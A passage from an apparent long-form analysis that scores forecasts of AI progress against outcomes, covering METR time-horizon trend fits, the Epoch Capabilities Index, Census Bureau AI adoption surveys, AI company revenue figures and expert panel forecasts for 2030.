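Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best Elo rating is 1,350 today and rises by 100 a year, and that the S-curve is σ(0.015 × (Elo − 1,350)). The forecast is 50% today, 82% in a year and 95% in two years. If the rating turns out to be 50 points below the trend, the one-year forecast is 14 points too high, but the two-year forecast is only 5 points too high. An error in the trend therefore changes the forecast most when the benchmark is in the steep middle of its curve.

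### The backtest

The researchers took 38 models with scores on six benchmarks, including the hardest level of MATH, and sorted them by release date into four groups of about equal size. They fitted each method to the first group to predict the second, to the first two to predict the third, and to the first three to predict the fourth. Forecasters call this an expanding-window backtest because the window of past data grows each time. The researchers left the target benchmark out of the principal component calculation to avoid leaking answers.

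The table gives the typical error on frontier models (the square root of the average squared miss). An error of 0.1 is about ten percentage points.

| Route to the benchmark score | From release date | From training computing |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.125 | 0.119 |
| Through the Elo rating | 0.095 | 0.197 |
| Through the first principal component | 0.082 | 0.105 |

All four straight lines from an input to an ability measure fitted past data very well, with R² (the share of variation that a line accounts for) above 0.91. Known Elo ratings also predicted benchmark scores well, with an error of 0.080 across all models. But predicting Elo from computing, and then scores from the predicted Elo, gave the worst result, missing by nearly 20 points.

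The difference between 0.082 and 0.095 is much weaker evidence. Few models are on the frontier, and some test windows lasted only two months, so the order of the two best paths could be due to chance. The researchers compared the six paths only with each other. A no-change forecast would have been a useful baseline, particularly over such short windows.

For their real forecasts they used the second-best path, from release date through Elo, because nearly all models have an Elo rating. Many models lack a full set of benchmark scores, and companies no longer disclose the training compute of most frontier models.

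### The forecasts for January 2026

The researchers then forecast three of the benchmarks in AI Digest's 2025 survey. Their low forecast used their own tests, which gave each model a simple set of tools, and their high forecast also used the best published results. Scores from the two sources can differ widely. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with the simple tools and 62.2% with the best public ones, a gap three times the method's typical error in the backtest.

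| Benchmark | Low forecast | High forecast | Survey median | Outcome at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | none | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The outcomes are record scores, so the high forecast is the one to grade. It missed by 6.1 points on SWE-bench Verified and 16 on Cybench, slightly less than the survey's median respondent on both. It beat the no-change forecast comfortably on Cybench and narrowly on SWE-bench Verified. A simple formula with two fitted steps did about as well as the median of some 400 people. The formula and the survey median erred in the same direction on both benchmarks, so averaging them would have improved accuracy little.

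The formula did much worse on RE-Bench. The researchers had scores for only eight models, all from METR, which had made little effort to get the best performance out of them, so 0.73 was not a forecast of the record score. They also expected a score of 1, the level of human experts, around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. The record had passed 1 by the end of 2025. An interval nearly eight years wide is hard to prove wrong and of little use for planning.

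Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too conservative, because almost all their data came from models that improved through more or better initial training. OpenAI's o1 had just introduced a different source of gains, training models to reason at length before answering. The results on Cybench and RE-Bench are consistent with that warning, but those on SWE-bench Verified are not. The formula assumes that scores will climb towards 100%, which may have made the SWE-bench Verified forecast too high, since all the models that Epoch AI tested had together solved only 87% of the problems.

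### Exponential growth or an S-curve

A time horizon has no upper limit, so researchers can argue about the shape of its long-run trend. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. The trend's fit on a logarithmic scale had an R² of 0.98. The team predicted that within five years AI systems would be able to do many software tasks that take people a month.

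METR rejects a straight line and a hyperbola because they fit worse. It rejects an S-curve because growth has shown no sign of slowing. The early part of an S-curve looks just like an exponential, so small changes in the data would move the estimated ceiling enormously.

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to METR's estimates for 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where growth stops speeding up and begins to slow, was 6 June 2025, eight months before they published. They also considered continued exponential growth plausible, and wanted to show that the data didn't settle which pattern was right.

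They also proposed an explanation for how growth could look exponential and then stop:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Here "base" is the ability a model gets from ordinary training and "reasoning" is the extra ability it gets from being trained to reason. Each follows its own S-curve. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of evenly spaced S-curves grows exponentially at first, slows gradually as each component levels off, and flattens after the last inflection point. In their fit, base ability reached its inflection point in November 2024 and reasoning would reach its own on 6 June 2026. On this view, exponential growth has come from separate technologies that happened to arrive in time, and it will continue only if another one arrives. The main disagreement is over whether to expect one, and Ge and colleagues say that only knowledge of the field can answer that question.

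#### The fit

The S-curve's average squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, which means typical misses of about 5 and 18 minutes. But Ge and colleagues chose the S-curve to minimise errors in minutes, while METR's exponential minimises errors in logarithms. GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes and GPT-5's was 137. A curve that puts GPT-4 at 8 minutes is wrong by a factor of two but adds only 16 to the total squared error, while one that puts GPT-5 at 151 is wrong by a tenth and adds 196. The comparison therefore favours whichever curve follows the latest few models most closely. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't fair, and that every error they report is for data the curves were fitted to.

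#### The check

The S-curve that fitted the past data best was the first curve to fail. An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. The record horizon was about 110 minutes in April 2025 and 137 minutes in August, so a curve that follows these records closely and has its inflection point in June must level off at roughly four hours. METR had published a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025, seven weeks before the paper appeared. In February, eleven days after the paper appeared, METR added Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon it corrected to about 12 hours in March. Even the lower end of that model's very wide interval, 5.3 hours, is above the ceiling.

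The two-part model lasted longer. Its projection and METR's stayed close until about 3 July 2026, then diverged. Doubling every seven months from 110 minutes gives just under eight hours at that date, but METR's measurements had already passed that level in February, so both projections were too low before they diverged.

We can test the simplest rules over a full year. The table starts each rule from the November 2025 record of 4 hours 49 minutes and compares its forecast with the 27 hours that Kinniment and colleagues measured for the strongest public models in November 2026.

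| Rule | Forecast for November 2026 | Miss, in doublings |
|---|---|---|
| S-curve with a four-hour ceiling | 4 hours | 2.8 too low |
| No change | 4.8 hours | 2.5 too low |
| Doubling every 7 months | 16 hours | 0.8 too low |
| Doubling every 131 days | 33 hours | 0.3 too high |
| Ten-fold growth a year | 48 hours | 0.8 too high |

The 131-day rate is METR's January 2026 estimate for the period since 2023, and the ten-fold growth estimate comes from the LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons*. The exponential rules did far better than the S-curve, but it is less certain which exponential did best, because METR changed its tasks in between. Of the rules in the table, the 131-day one is closest if the true figure is anywhere between 23 and 40 hours.

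Other reasonable doubling times give broadly similar figures. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), two forecasters cut their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months, one to 4 and the other to 4.5. From the same starting point, a doubling time of 5.5 months gives 22 hours, 4.5 months gives 31 and 4 months gives 39. One year's result isn't enough to judge whether the revision was an improvement.

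#### New tasks and the doubling time

Kinniment and colleagues report that time horizons now double about every 3.6 months, which is almost exactly ten-fold growth a year. That rules out a plateau for now. METR's published records rose more slowly. They went from 4 hours 49 minutes to 27 hours in a year, which is one doubling every 4.8 months. The rise to 27 hours from the corrected 12 hours for February's Opus 4.6 is one doubling every eight months.

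These figures conflict because they combine estimates from different sets of tasks. A 3.6-month doubling time could have held all year only if the best model of November 2025 had a horizon of about 2.7 hours on the new scale, instead of 4.8. A smaller change of tasks in January had a similar effect. In METR's (2026) comparison, the doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but the estimate since 2023 fell by a fifth.

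### Three curves with the same past

Extrapolation generally produces a spread like the one in these forecasts. For example, five measurements taken four months apart might show the horizon doubling each time, from 15 minutes to 4 hours. The table shows three curves that pass close to all five measurements. The S-curve has a ceiling of 20 hours. In the accelerating curve, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

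| Month | Exponential | S-curve | Accelerating |
|---|---|---|---|
| −16 | 0.25 hours | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| −12 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| −8 | 1.0 | 1.05 | 0.93 |
| −4 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| 0 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| +6 | 11 | 8.5 | 18 |
| +12 | 32 | 14 | 114 |

Over the past sixteen months, neither alternative curve differs from the exponential by more than 8%, but twelve months later the highest of the three forecasts is eight times the lowest. The measurements are too imprecise to distinguish the curves. METR's interval for Opus 4.6, the last point, ran from less than half its central estimate to more than five times it, so even a much worse fit than these three would be acceptable.

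More flexible curves make the problem worse, because every extra parameter lets a curve follow the noise in past data more closely. A real test requires fixing the curve, the date and the scoring before the new data arrive. Ge and colleagues ask for this kind of check as data accumulate.

A trend for a related measure failed such a test within a few months. Researchers had estimated how long a task AI models can do without first writing out any reasoning. Using data from 2019 to April 2026, they predicted that this time horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and would reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. In September 2026, five months after the data ended, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* put the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The model could do nearly all the tasks, so the range of possible values is wide, from 8 minutes to an hour. Even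 8 minutes was ahead of the forecast.

### Doubts about what a time horizon measures

Even if the shape of the trend were settled, we would still need to know whether equal steps on METR's scale are equal steps in ability. Nguyen and Fithian examined this in October 2026 by refitting METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of a task's length, t, makes it harder for an AI system by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian replaced log₂(t) in the formula with a flexible rising curve, f(log₂ t), shared by all the systems, and estimated its shape from the data.

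A second version gives each task its own hidden difficulty, which depends on the task's length, its family of similar tasks and chance. It also allows the results of a system's repeated attempts at the same task to be correlated. If attempts were independent, about 60% of the sets of repeated attempts would be all successes or all failures. The actual share was 83%, so six attempts at a task provide much less information than six independent attempts would.

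One analysis found that task difficulty barely rises as task length goes from 2 to 30 minutes. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. Some of the growth in horizons during the GPT-4 era overstated the gain in ability.

To test their curves, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five parts, hid each part in turn and predicted the results on it. Both versions had better average scores than a strengthened form of METR's method on all twelve measures. Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for the strongest systems the methods give nearly the same results. This is a fair test on unseen tasks, but it doesn't test forecasting, because the fit doesn't use release dates. Nguyen and Fithian don't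 dispute the exponential growth.

Their result matters for extrapolation because the link between task length and difficulty may not stay steady beyond 30 hours. Suppose ability rises by one unit every four months and each doubling of task length requires one more unit, so the horizon doubles every four months. If each doubling of longer tasks takes two units, the doubling time becomes eight months. If it takes half a unit, the doubling time becomes two months. A forecaster would see the trend slow down or speed up even though ability was rising at the same rate.

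Human time may also be a poor guide to difficulty outside software. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's finding that human time hardly predicted AI success at understanding videos, and another team's similar result for a broad range of paid work. Even among METR's own tasks, 29% had no usable human timing and relied on an expert's estimate instead.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October 2026 its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's type of curve through the middle of each range gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. That is one doubling every five months, a little slower than METR's rate, but the October level is about a twelfth of METR's 27 hours. The estimate is crude because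 each curve has only two points, but it supports Naam's argument that extrapolations of METR's chart greatly overstate the length of the real research tasks AI can complete, and that the gap is growing. A trend that accurately forecasts METR's next measurement can still poorly forecast what a research team can hand over to AI.

METR has also begun to measure research tasks that are harder to check. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). No trend exists yet for such tasks.

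Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, goes further and argues that no measure of AI has units that always represent the same amount of improvement. If that is right, data can't settle whether AI is improving exponentially, because the answer depends on the scale. We can still score forecasts of a particular measure without knowing how much improvement each unit represents.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

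The same progress can be linear on one scale and exponential on another. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the index's best score had been rising linearly, by about 14 points a year, since September 2024. As a rule of thumb, five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon, which implies that the horizon had been doubling every 4.3 months.

The straight-line forecast was too low in 2026. It started the year at 154 and, at 14 points a year, would have reached about 166 by early November. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it within days. The previous record, 169 for GPT-6 Astra, was already above the line. The November scores came about seven months earlier than the line predicted. The forecast still missed by less than a no-change forecast would have, 8 points against 20.

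We can't yet work out the new rate from the records. A rise of 20 points in just over ten months is about 23 points a year. But the record rises only when there is a new release, so a calculation that ends on the day of a new record makes growth look faster. If nobody beat 174 until mid-February 2027, the rate up to then would be about 18 points a year.

Forecasters also need to decide whether the trend line has shifted or become steeper. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* acknowledges that the public models alone can support a shift, with one jump at Anthropic's Mythos and the old pace otherwise, but rejects that reading once internal models are included. The best public score in November 2027 should be about 188 if the line has only shifted and about 197 if the pace really is 23 points a year. By the rule of thumb, that nine-point difference is a factor of about 3.5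 in time horizon.

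## Forecasts of adoption and revenue checked against outcomes

We can't predict from benchmark trends how many firms will use AI or how much they will pay for it. Few forecasts of either have reached their target dates. The largest set that can be checked comes from businesses, because the US Census Bureau regularly asks them whether they use AI and whether they expect to.

### Firms' forecasts of their own AI use

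The bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey samples 1.2 million businesses, split into six groups. The bureau contacts a different group every two weeks, so each firm answers four or five times before a new yearly sample begins. Since September 2023 the bureau has asked each business whether it used AI in the last two weeks and whether it expects to use AI in the next six months. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, counts about 20,000 responses per round in late 2025.

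*AI Expectations and Outcomes*, by Highfill and Samuels of the Bureau of Economic Analysis, another US statistical agency, compares the share of firms that expected to use AI with the share that reported using it six months later. They describe a learning curve from 2023 to 2026, in which AI use at first grew more slowly than firms expected, then briefly faster, and then at about the expected rate. The expected share was within 2 percentage points of the actual share on average, with large differences between industries, according to the bureau's *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*.

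A 2-point error is large when only 4% of firms use AI. TechInformed reports that firms' answers in the third quarter of 2023 implied that the share using AI would grow by more than 25% in six months, but it grew by 14%. Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, puts the share at 4.6% at the start of 2024, which implies a share of about 4.0% when the firms answered. The table adds two later cases with rounded figures. The 7% for early 2025 comes from the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026).

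| When firms answered | Use at the time | Expected use | Use six months later | Error of firms' forecast | Error of no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2023 | 4.0% | 5.0% | 4.6% | 0.4 too high | 0.6 too low |
| Early 2025 | 7% | 9% | 9% | about 0 | 2 too low |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 18% | 20% | 21% | 1 too low | 3 too low |

In 2023 the firms' forecasts barely beat a forecast of no change, and they expected nearly twice the growth that occurred. By 2025 their forecasts were clearly better than a forecast of no change. The firms also anticipated a turning point, which a trend line can't do. Goldschlag found that the share of firms expecting to use AI began to climb in August 2024, while actual use was still on its old trend and didn't speed up until about six months later.

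The share of firms that answer yes can understate later use. Suppose 18 firms in 100 use AI and will continue, and 20 others each have a 30% chance of starting. Those 20 will probably answer no, so the survey would forecast 18%, but the likely outcome is 24%. The wording of the questions can also make the forecast too high. A firm that tries AI once in the next six months and then drops it was right to answer yes, but it will probably not be using AI in the two weeks that the later question covers. About a tenth of firms answer that they don't know. Some of the recent accuracy may come from errors that cancel, and comparing totals can't show whether the firms that expected to use AI were the ones that did.

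Whether a forecast looks slightly too high or too low also depends on the dates compared. In November 2025, 17.3% of firms used AI, and firms expected the rate to rise about 4 points, to roughly 21%. That forecast was about 1.5 points too high compared with the early May 2026 rate of 19.8%, reported in the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, but 1 point too low compared with the quarterly figures in the table. By July the rate was 21.7%, according to a WeWork analysis of the Census data in Poets&Quants for Undergrads' *TIME's 2026 Best Colleges Ranking*.

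The same caution applies to individual industries. TechInformed reports that firms in finance and professional services underestimated the growth in their AI use between the end of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. In finance, about 30% of firms used AI at the end of 2025, and firms expected that share to rise by about 3 points. The rate in early May was 33.9%, so by that measure the forecast was about one point too low. Goldschlag puts the standard error of industry figures at 1 to 3 points, so the miss could be noise.

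Firms' reasons for adopting AI were a poorer guide to what followed. Highfill and Samuels compared the motives early adopters gave for using AI in 2016 to 2018 with later production data for their industries. Productivity grew faster where adopters more often wanted to expand their range of goods or services. Where they wanted to automate labour, the contribution of labour to output growth did not fall significantly. These motives were not forecasts for a specific date, and industry-wide data may not reflect what happened at the firms that used AI.

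### How the measure decides the verdict

Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked firms about AI used "in producing goods or services". It then changed the phrase to "in any of its business functions", and the measured rate of AI use rose from about 10% to 17%. Interviews had shown that some firms answered no because they didn't think of themselves as producers, and others because they used AI only for work such as hiring or accounting. Allen reports that the rate rose by 47% in professional services but by 159% in manufacturing.

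The new question is closer to what most people mean by using AI, but its results can't be compared directly with earlier ones. Nobody can properly score a forecast made in the summer of 2025 about the end of that year, because by then the bureau had stopped asking the question it was about. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* reports that a Census economist who opposed the change said it meant starting all over again.

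The table compares a hypothetical forecast, made in mid-2025, that 20% of US businesses would use AI by the end of the year with seven published figures. The first figure dates from September and the others from between November and the turn of the year.

| Source | What it counts | Result | Error of a 20% forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, old question | Firms using AI to produce goods or services | 10% | 10 too high |
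| Census Bureau, new question | Firms using AI in any business function | 18% | 2 too high |
| Census Bureau, weighted by employment | Share of workers at firms using AI | 32% | 12 too low |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Workers using generative AI on the job | 41% | 21 too low |
| Ramp | Businesses among its customers that pay for AI | 46.6% | 27 too low |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Share of workers at firms using language models | 54% | 34 too low |
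| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Share of workers at firms using any AI | 78% | 58 too low |

The forecast is nearly right by the new Census question, twice as high as the result from the old one, and far too low by the other measures. Only the firm-weighted Census rows measure the share of all US businesses. The other rows measure different things, but analysts quote all of the rows as rates of AI adoption.

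Much of the gap between surveys comes from whether they weight by firms or by workers. Firms with at least 250 employees are 0.9% of US firms but employ 56% of workers, and the Census Bureau found that 37% of them use AI. Among firms with 100 to 249 employees, the rate was 32%. If we assume 25% for firms with 50 to 99 employees and 18% for smaller ones, then 19% of firms use AI, but 31% of workers are at a firm that does. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports similar figures from the survey itself, 18% and 32%.

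Weighting can't explain the remaining gap between 32% and 78%. Allen suggests that who answers also matters. The Survey of Business Uncertainty, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta runs, questions senior executives. They may know more about AI use at their firms than the people who fill in the Census form, but they may also feel pressure to report it. Executives also gave high figures in *Firm Data on AI* (2026), which found in parallel surveys across four countries that 69% of businesses used AI.

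Ramp, which sells corporate payment cards and expense software, counts its customers' spending, so its data don't depend on how respondents understand a question. But those customers aren't a random sample of US firms, and the data miss free use, such as Google's Gemini inside an office software plan that a firm already has.

Surveys of the same population can produce different estimates of AI adoption. The Real-Time Population Survey found that 41% of workers used generative AI on the job, while a Pew Research Center survey found that 21% used AI in their jobs, according to The Next Web (2026).

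The accuracy of a growth forecast, like that of a level forecast, depends on which measure of adoption it is checked against. The old Census rate of AI use among firms grew by 68% in the year to September 2025, while the share of workers using generative AI grew by 31% in the year to November. A forecast of 50% growth would have been too low for firms and too high for workers. In percentage points, however, the rise was larger among workers (9.7 points) than among firms (3.9 points).

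Researchers also can't reliably convert one measure into another. European statisticians ask firms whether they use any of eight AI technologies for any purpose, and separately whether they use them in production. The rate for any purpose is on average five times the rate for production. Economists writing for the St. Louis Fed applied the European relationship to the 7% of US firms that used AI in production in early 2025, and estimated that 34% used it for some purpose. The same method gives 45% for October, when the production rate was 10%. In response to the new Census question, 17% of firms reported using AI. The economists think a list of technologies reminds respondents of uses that a single general question misses, so some of the gap may reflect undercounting in the United States.

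### The revenue forecast for 2025

AI Digest asked respondents to its 2025 survey to forecast the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of that year. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the outcome was $30.4 billion, nearly twice as much. The error is 0.64 on a natural log scale, compared with about 1.56 for a forecast of no change from the true starting level. Respondents correctly expected rapid growth but greatly underestimated it.

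Part of the error may come from the survey's outdated starting figure, which was $4.7 billion instead of about $6.4 billion because it used August revenue for OpenAI. How much of the error this explains depends on how the respondents used the figure:

- If they took $4.7 billion as the level at the end of 2024, they expected 3.4-fold growth in a year. The same growth from $6.4 billion gives $21.8 billion, so the outdated figure explains $5.8 billion of the $14.4 billion miss, or about half of the error on a log scale.
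- If they noticed that the figure dated from August, they had sixteen months of growth to forecast. Growth of 2.5-fold a year over that period gives $16 billion, and passes through $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. The outdated figure then explains none of the error.

Many respondents wrote that they were extrapolating growth of two- to three-fold a year, which fits the second reading better. Epoch AI applied three-fold growth to the corrected starting figure, which gives $19.2 billion. On any of these readings, at least half of the error came from underestimating growth, which was about 4.8-fold.

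Respondents might also have forecast revenue over the whole year instead of the quantity they were asked about. OpenAI took in $13.1 billion during 2025, according to The Daily Upside's *As Costs Mount, OpenAI Touts Early Advertising Win*, and Anthropic took in $4.6 billion, according to Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap*. The $16 billion forecast would have been only about 10% below their combined $17.7 billion.

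Epoch AI doubts that confusion between annualized and full-year revenue explains the miss. Of the 33 respondents who explained their forecasts, nine referred explicitly to annualized revenue, two clearly meant full-year revenue, and the rest were vague. Eli Lifland pointed out that the survey's starting figures were themselves annualized, so anyone who multiplied them by a growth rate would have forecast the right quantity, whatever they called it.

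The respondents expected unusually fast progress and forecast benchmark scores fairly well, but revenue grew much faster than they predicted. This is contrary to a common expectation that AI's capabilities will outpace its economic effects. The result comes from one question about three closely related companies, so it can't show that forecasters generally underestimate AI's commercial growth.

### OpenAI's annualized revenue in 2026

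Forecasters in the 2025 case had an agreed outcome, but reports of OpenAI's revenue for September 2026 differed. That month, news organisations reported that its annualized revenue was approaching $70 billion. Reuters' *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate* (2026) later put the figure for the same month at almost $50 billion.

Much of the difference is in how the companies record sales through partners. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) gives the example of a customer who pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider. Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of some partner sales. Accountants can defend either method, depending on which company controls the relationship with the customer. Reuters' source said the higher OpenAI figure came mainly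 from an attempt to make it directly comparable with Anthropic's.

Other accounts of the earlier figure, which CNBC gave as $68 billion, differ in detail. A source quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* said that it counted gross revenue from partnerships. Business Today reports that investors calculated it themselves. After OpenAI told them that revenue had grown by 70%, they added that percentage to the $40 billion the company was said to have reached in August, which gives exactly $68 billion.

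If Business Today is right, the investors probably applied the growth rate to the wrong starting point. Revenue that grew 70% to $50 billion started at about $29 billion. That is close to OpenAI's second-quarter revenue of $6.7 billion, which comes to about $27 billion a year, so the 70% may have covered growth since the spring. The investors' starting figure would then have been too recent, whereas AI Digest's was too old.

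The partners' cut alone is also unlikely to explain a gap this large if OpenAI's terms resemble Anthropic's. Reuters calculates that Anthropic pays partners about 16% of what it earns through them, and that these sales were half of its 2025 revenue. Anthropic's total would therefore fall by about 8% if it counted only its own share, in line with the 6% to 10% that a source gave Axios. Even if partners took 16% of every OpenAI sale, $50 billion net would be only $59.5 billion gross. To reach $70 billion, either some partners must keep a much larger share, or OpenAI must leave some sales out entirely. Reuters says OpenAI does leave out sales through Amazon's and Google's cloud services.

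Suppose one forecaster had predicted $48 billion for September and another $66 billion. On a log scale, their errors are 0.04 and 0.28 if the answer is $50 billion, but 0.38 and 0.06 if it is $70 billion, so the choice of accounting method determines which forecaster ranks higher.

A combined question like AI Digest's is even harder, because adding the companies' headline figures mixes the two accounting methods. Anthropic's $65 billion from July and OpenAI's $50 billion from September add up to $115 billion. The total would be about $135 billion if both companies counted partner sales in full, and about $110 billion if both counted only their own share. Organisers can prevent the dispute by naming the accounting method when they write the question, provided the companies publish enough data to apply it.

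### Forecasts from banks, research firms and the companies

Banks and market-research firms also forecast AI use and spending. ITPro's *Large enterprises could be wavering on AI adoption* reports a prediction by the Swiss bank UBS that AI use would soon pass 10% on the Census measure. The rate reached about 10% in September 2025 under the old question and was 17% two months later under the new one. The forecast looks correct, but it gave no specific date, and the change in wording alone would have pushed the rate past 10%.

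Forecasts of spending are often harder to check. Research firms such as Gartner and IDC publish estimates of total AI spending, and usually the only later figure to compare them with is the firm's own revised estimate, which uses its own definition of AI. The public scorekeepers described so far grade tournaments, panels, scenarios and essays, but none keeps a running record for banks and research firms, so buyers of these forecasts have no equivalent of the State of AI Report's list of 23 misses.

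AI companies' own forecasts are easier to test, because they can eventually be compared with the companies' accounts. The Daily Upside reports that OpenAI expects annual revenue of $280 billion by 2030. Reaching that from $13.1 billion in 2025 requires growth of about 85% a year, which implies revenue of about $24 billion in 2026. OpenAI's second-quarter revenue of $6.7 billion was slightly above that pace. Sources told Reuters that Anthropic's annualized revenue would reach $100 billion by the end of 2026, a forecast that can be checked within weeks.

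### LEAP's adoption forecasts for 2030

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports some of the most carefully specified adoption forecasts, but most of them won't resolve for years. The table shows four of the median expert's forecasts.

| Quantity | Starting figure | Forecast for 2030 | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US work hours assisted by generative AI | 2% | 18% | A later St. Louis Fed study, or a similar one that experts choose |
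| US ride-hailing trips in self-driving cars | 0.27% | 20% | Company reports, or a panel of outside experts |
| Adults using AI daily for companionship | 6% | 15% | Adults' own reports |
| Yearly global private investment in AI | $130 billion | $260 billion | The series published by Our World in Data |

The investment forecast already looks low. OpenAI raised $120 billion in a single round in 2026, according to The Daily Upside, which is nearly half of the median expert's forecast for global AI investment in 2030. The question will still resolve by one named data series, which covers only certain private deals and leaves out public companies' spending and data centres. Our World in Data warns that the series probably understates total investment. Naming a single source prevents arguments about how the question resolves, but the result may be a poor guide to AI investment as a whole.

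No official count of ride-hailing trips exists, so the Forecasting Research Institute divided Waymo's 36,000 paid rides a day by its own estimate of 13.6 million rides a day for the whole market. Reaching 20% by the end of 2030 would take a 75-fold increase in that share, or one doubling about every eleven months. If companies don't report enough to calculate the share, the institute will ask at least three experts on self-driving cars from outside the panel.

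The forecast of work hours has the same weakness as AI Digest's revenue question. The institute showed panelists a starting figure of 2% for November 2024, from an early version of the St. Louis Fed study. A later version gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. The median expert expected 4% for 2025, which was double the starting figure but no higher than the revised midpoint for 2024. If the panelists were thinking in multiples, a ninefold rise would reach 37% from the revised midpoint, compared with 18% from the original figure.

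The share of work hours that involve AI also depends on how much each user relies on it. In November 2024 about 31% of workers used generative AI on the job. If 4.1% of all work hours involved it, the average user had its help for about five hours of a 40-hour week. A year later 41% of workers used it. For the share of hours to reach 18% with that many users, the average user would need its help for about 18 hours a week. If 80% of workers used it, nine hours would be enough.

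Members of the public gave a median forecast of 10% for the share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030. Traders in a small Manifold market on the same question, *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*, put the middle of their distribution between 20% and 25%, with a 20% chance that the share would exceed half. Metaculus's *Labor Automation Tournament* has 93 questions on jobs, wages and AI use, some of which resolve in 2027, before LEAP's 2030 forecasts.

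The St. Louis Fed study's team is still surveying workers, most recently for *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026), so a later estimate of hours is likely. It may not be precise enough to show which group forecast best. If the 2030 estimate were 18%, with a range proportionally as wide as the 2024 one, it would run from 7% to 29%. That range would include the public's 10%, the experts' 18% and the traders' 20% to 25%, so the ranking of the groups would depend on the choice of midpoint.

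## Shared data and what AI companies choose to publish

Data from one team of economists will probably settle LEAP's forecast of AI-assisted work hours. Forecasts of AI capability likewise depend on a few organisations that test AI systems and publish the scores. If two forecasters rely on different records of what happened, each can score better than the other on their own record, and no scoring rule can determine which forecaster was more accurate.

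### Who keeps the record

Epoch AI keeps a broad record of benchmark scores. It runs some tests itself and collects other results from companies' reports and from public leaderboards run by benchmark makers and others. Its Capabilities Index now draws on 59 benchmarks. Epoch AI runs 13 of these itself, counting four old and new versions of FrontierMath separately. For most of its own runs, it publishes the model's full answers and the grade for each, so outsiders can investigate a surprising score. For FrontierMath, it publishes the model's answers to only a few public problems.

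METR has published the result of each attempt AI systems made at its 228 tasks, so Nguyen and Fithian could recalculate the time horizons and dispute METR's method while accepting its data.

Company announcements are often the earliest source of results for a new model, but companies choose which results to announce, so a record built only from announcements would make their models look too good. Epoch AI reduces this bias by adding its own results and those of independent leaderboards, which appear whether a model does well or badly. It also requires at least four benchmark results before it gives a model an index score.

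Epoch AI calculates all the index scores together, so new results can slightly change the score of a model it tested long ago. The rules of Manifold's 2026 market on the index allow for this by having the resolver use the latest official scores at the end of the year. The resolver may also adjust the scores or declare the question ambiguous if their meaning changes.

### Why an independent score differs from a company's

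Two organisations can test the same model on the same benchmark and get different scores. For tasks that take many steps, the score depends heavily on the scaffold, the software that gives the model its instructions and tools. The table shows some differences that Epoch AI has reported.

| What changed | Model and benchmark | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified | 11 points |
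| Scaffold | Kimi K2 Thinking on SWE-bench Verified | 15 points |
| Software connection to the model | MiniMax's model on tau-bench, which simulates customer service | 23 points |
| Settings of the test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 science questions | 10 points |

The last row compares Anthropic's reported 65% with the 55% that Epoch AI averaged over 16 runs. Chance would typically move a single run on 198 questions by about 3.5 points, so it is unlikely to explain the 10-point gap. Epoch AI attributes the gap to different settings, which testers often don't disclose. A gap this large was unusual, and most of the GPQA scores that developers reported were close to Epoch AI's own results.

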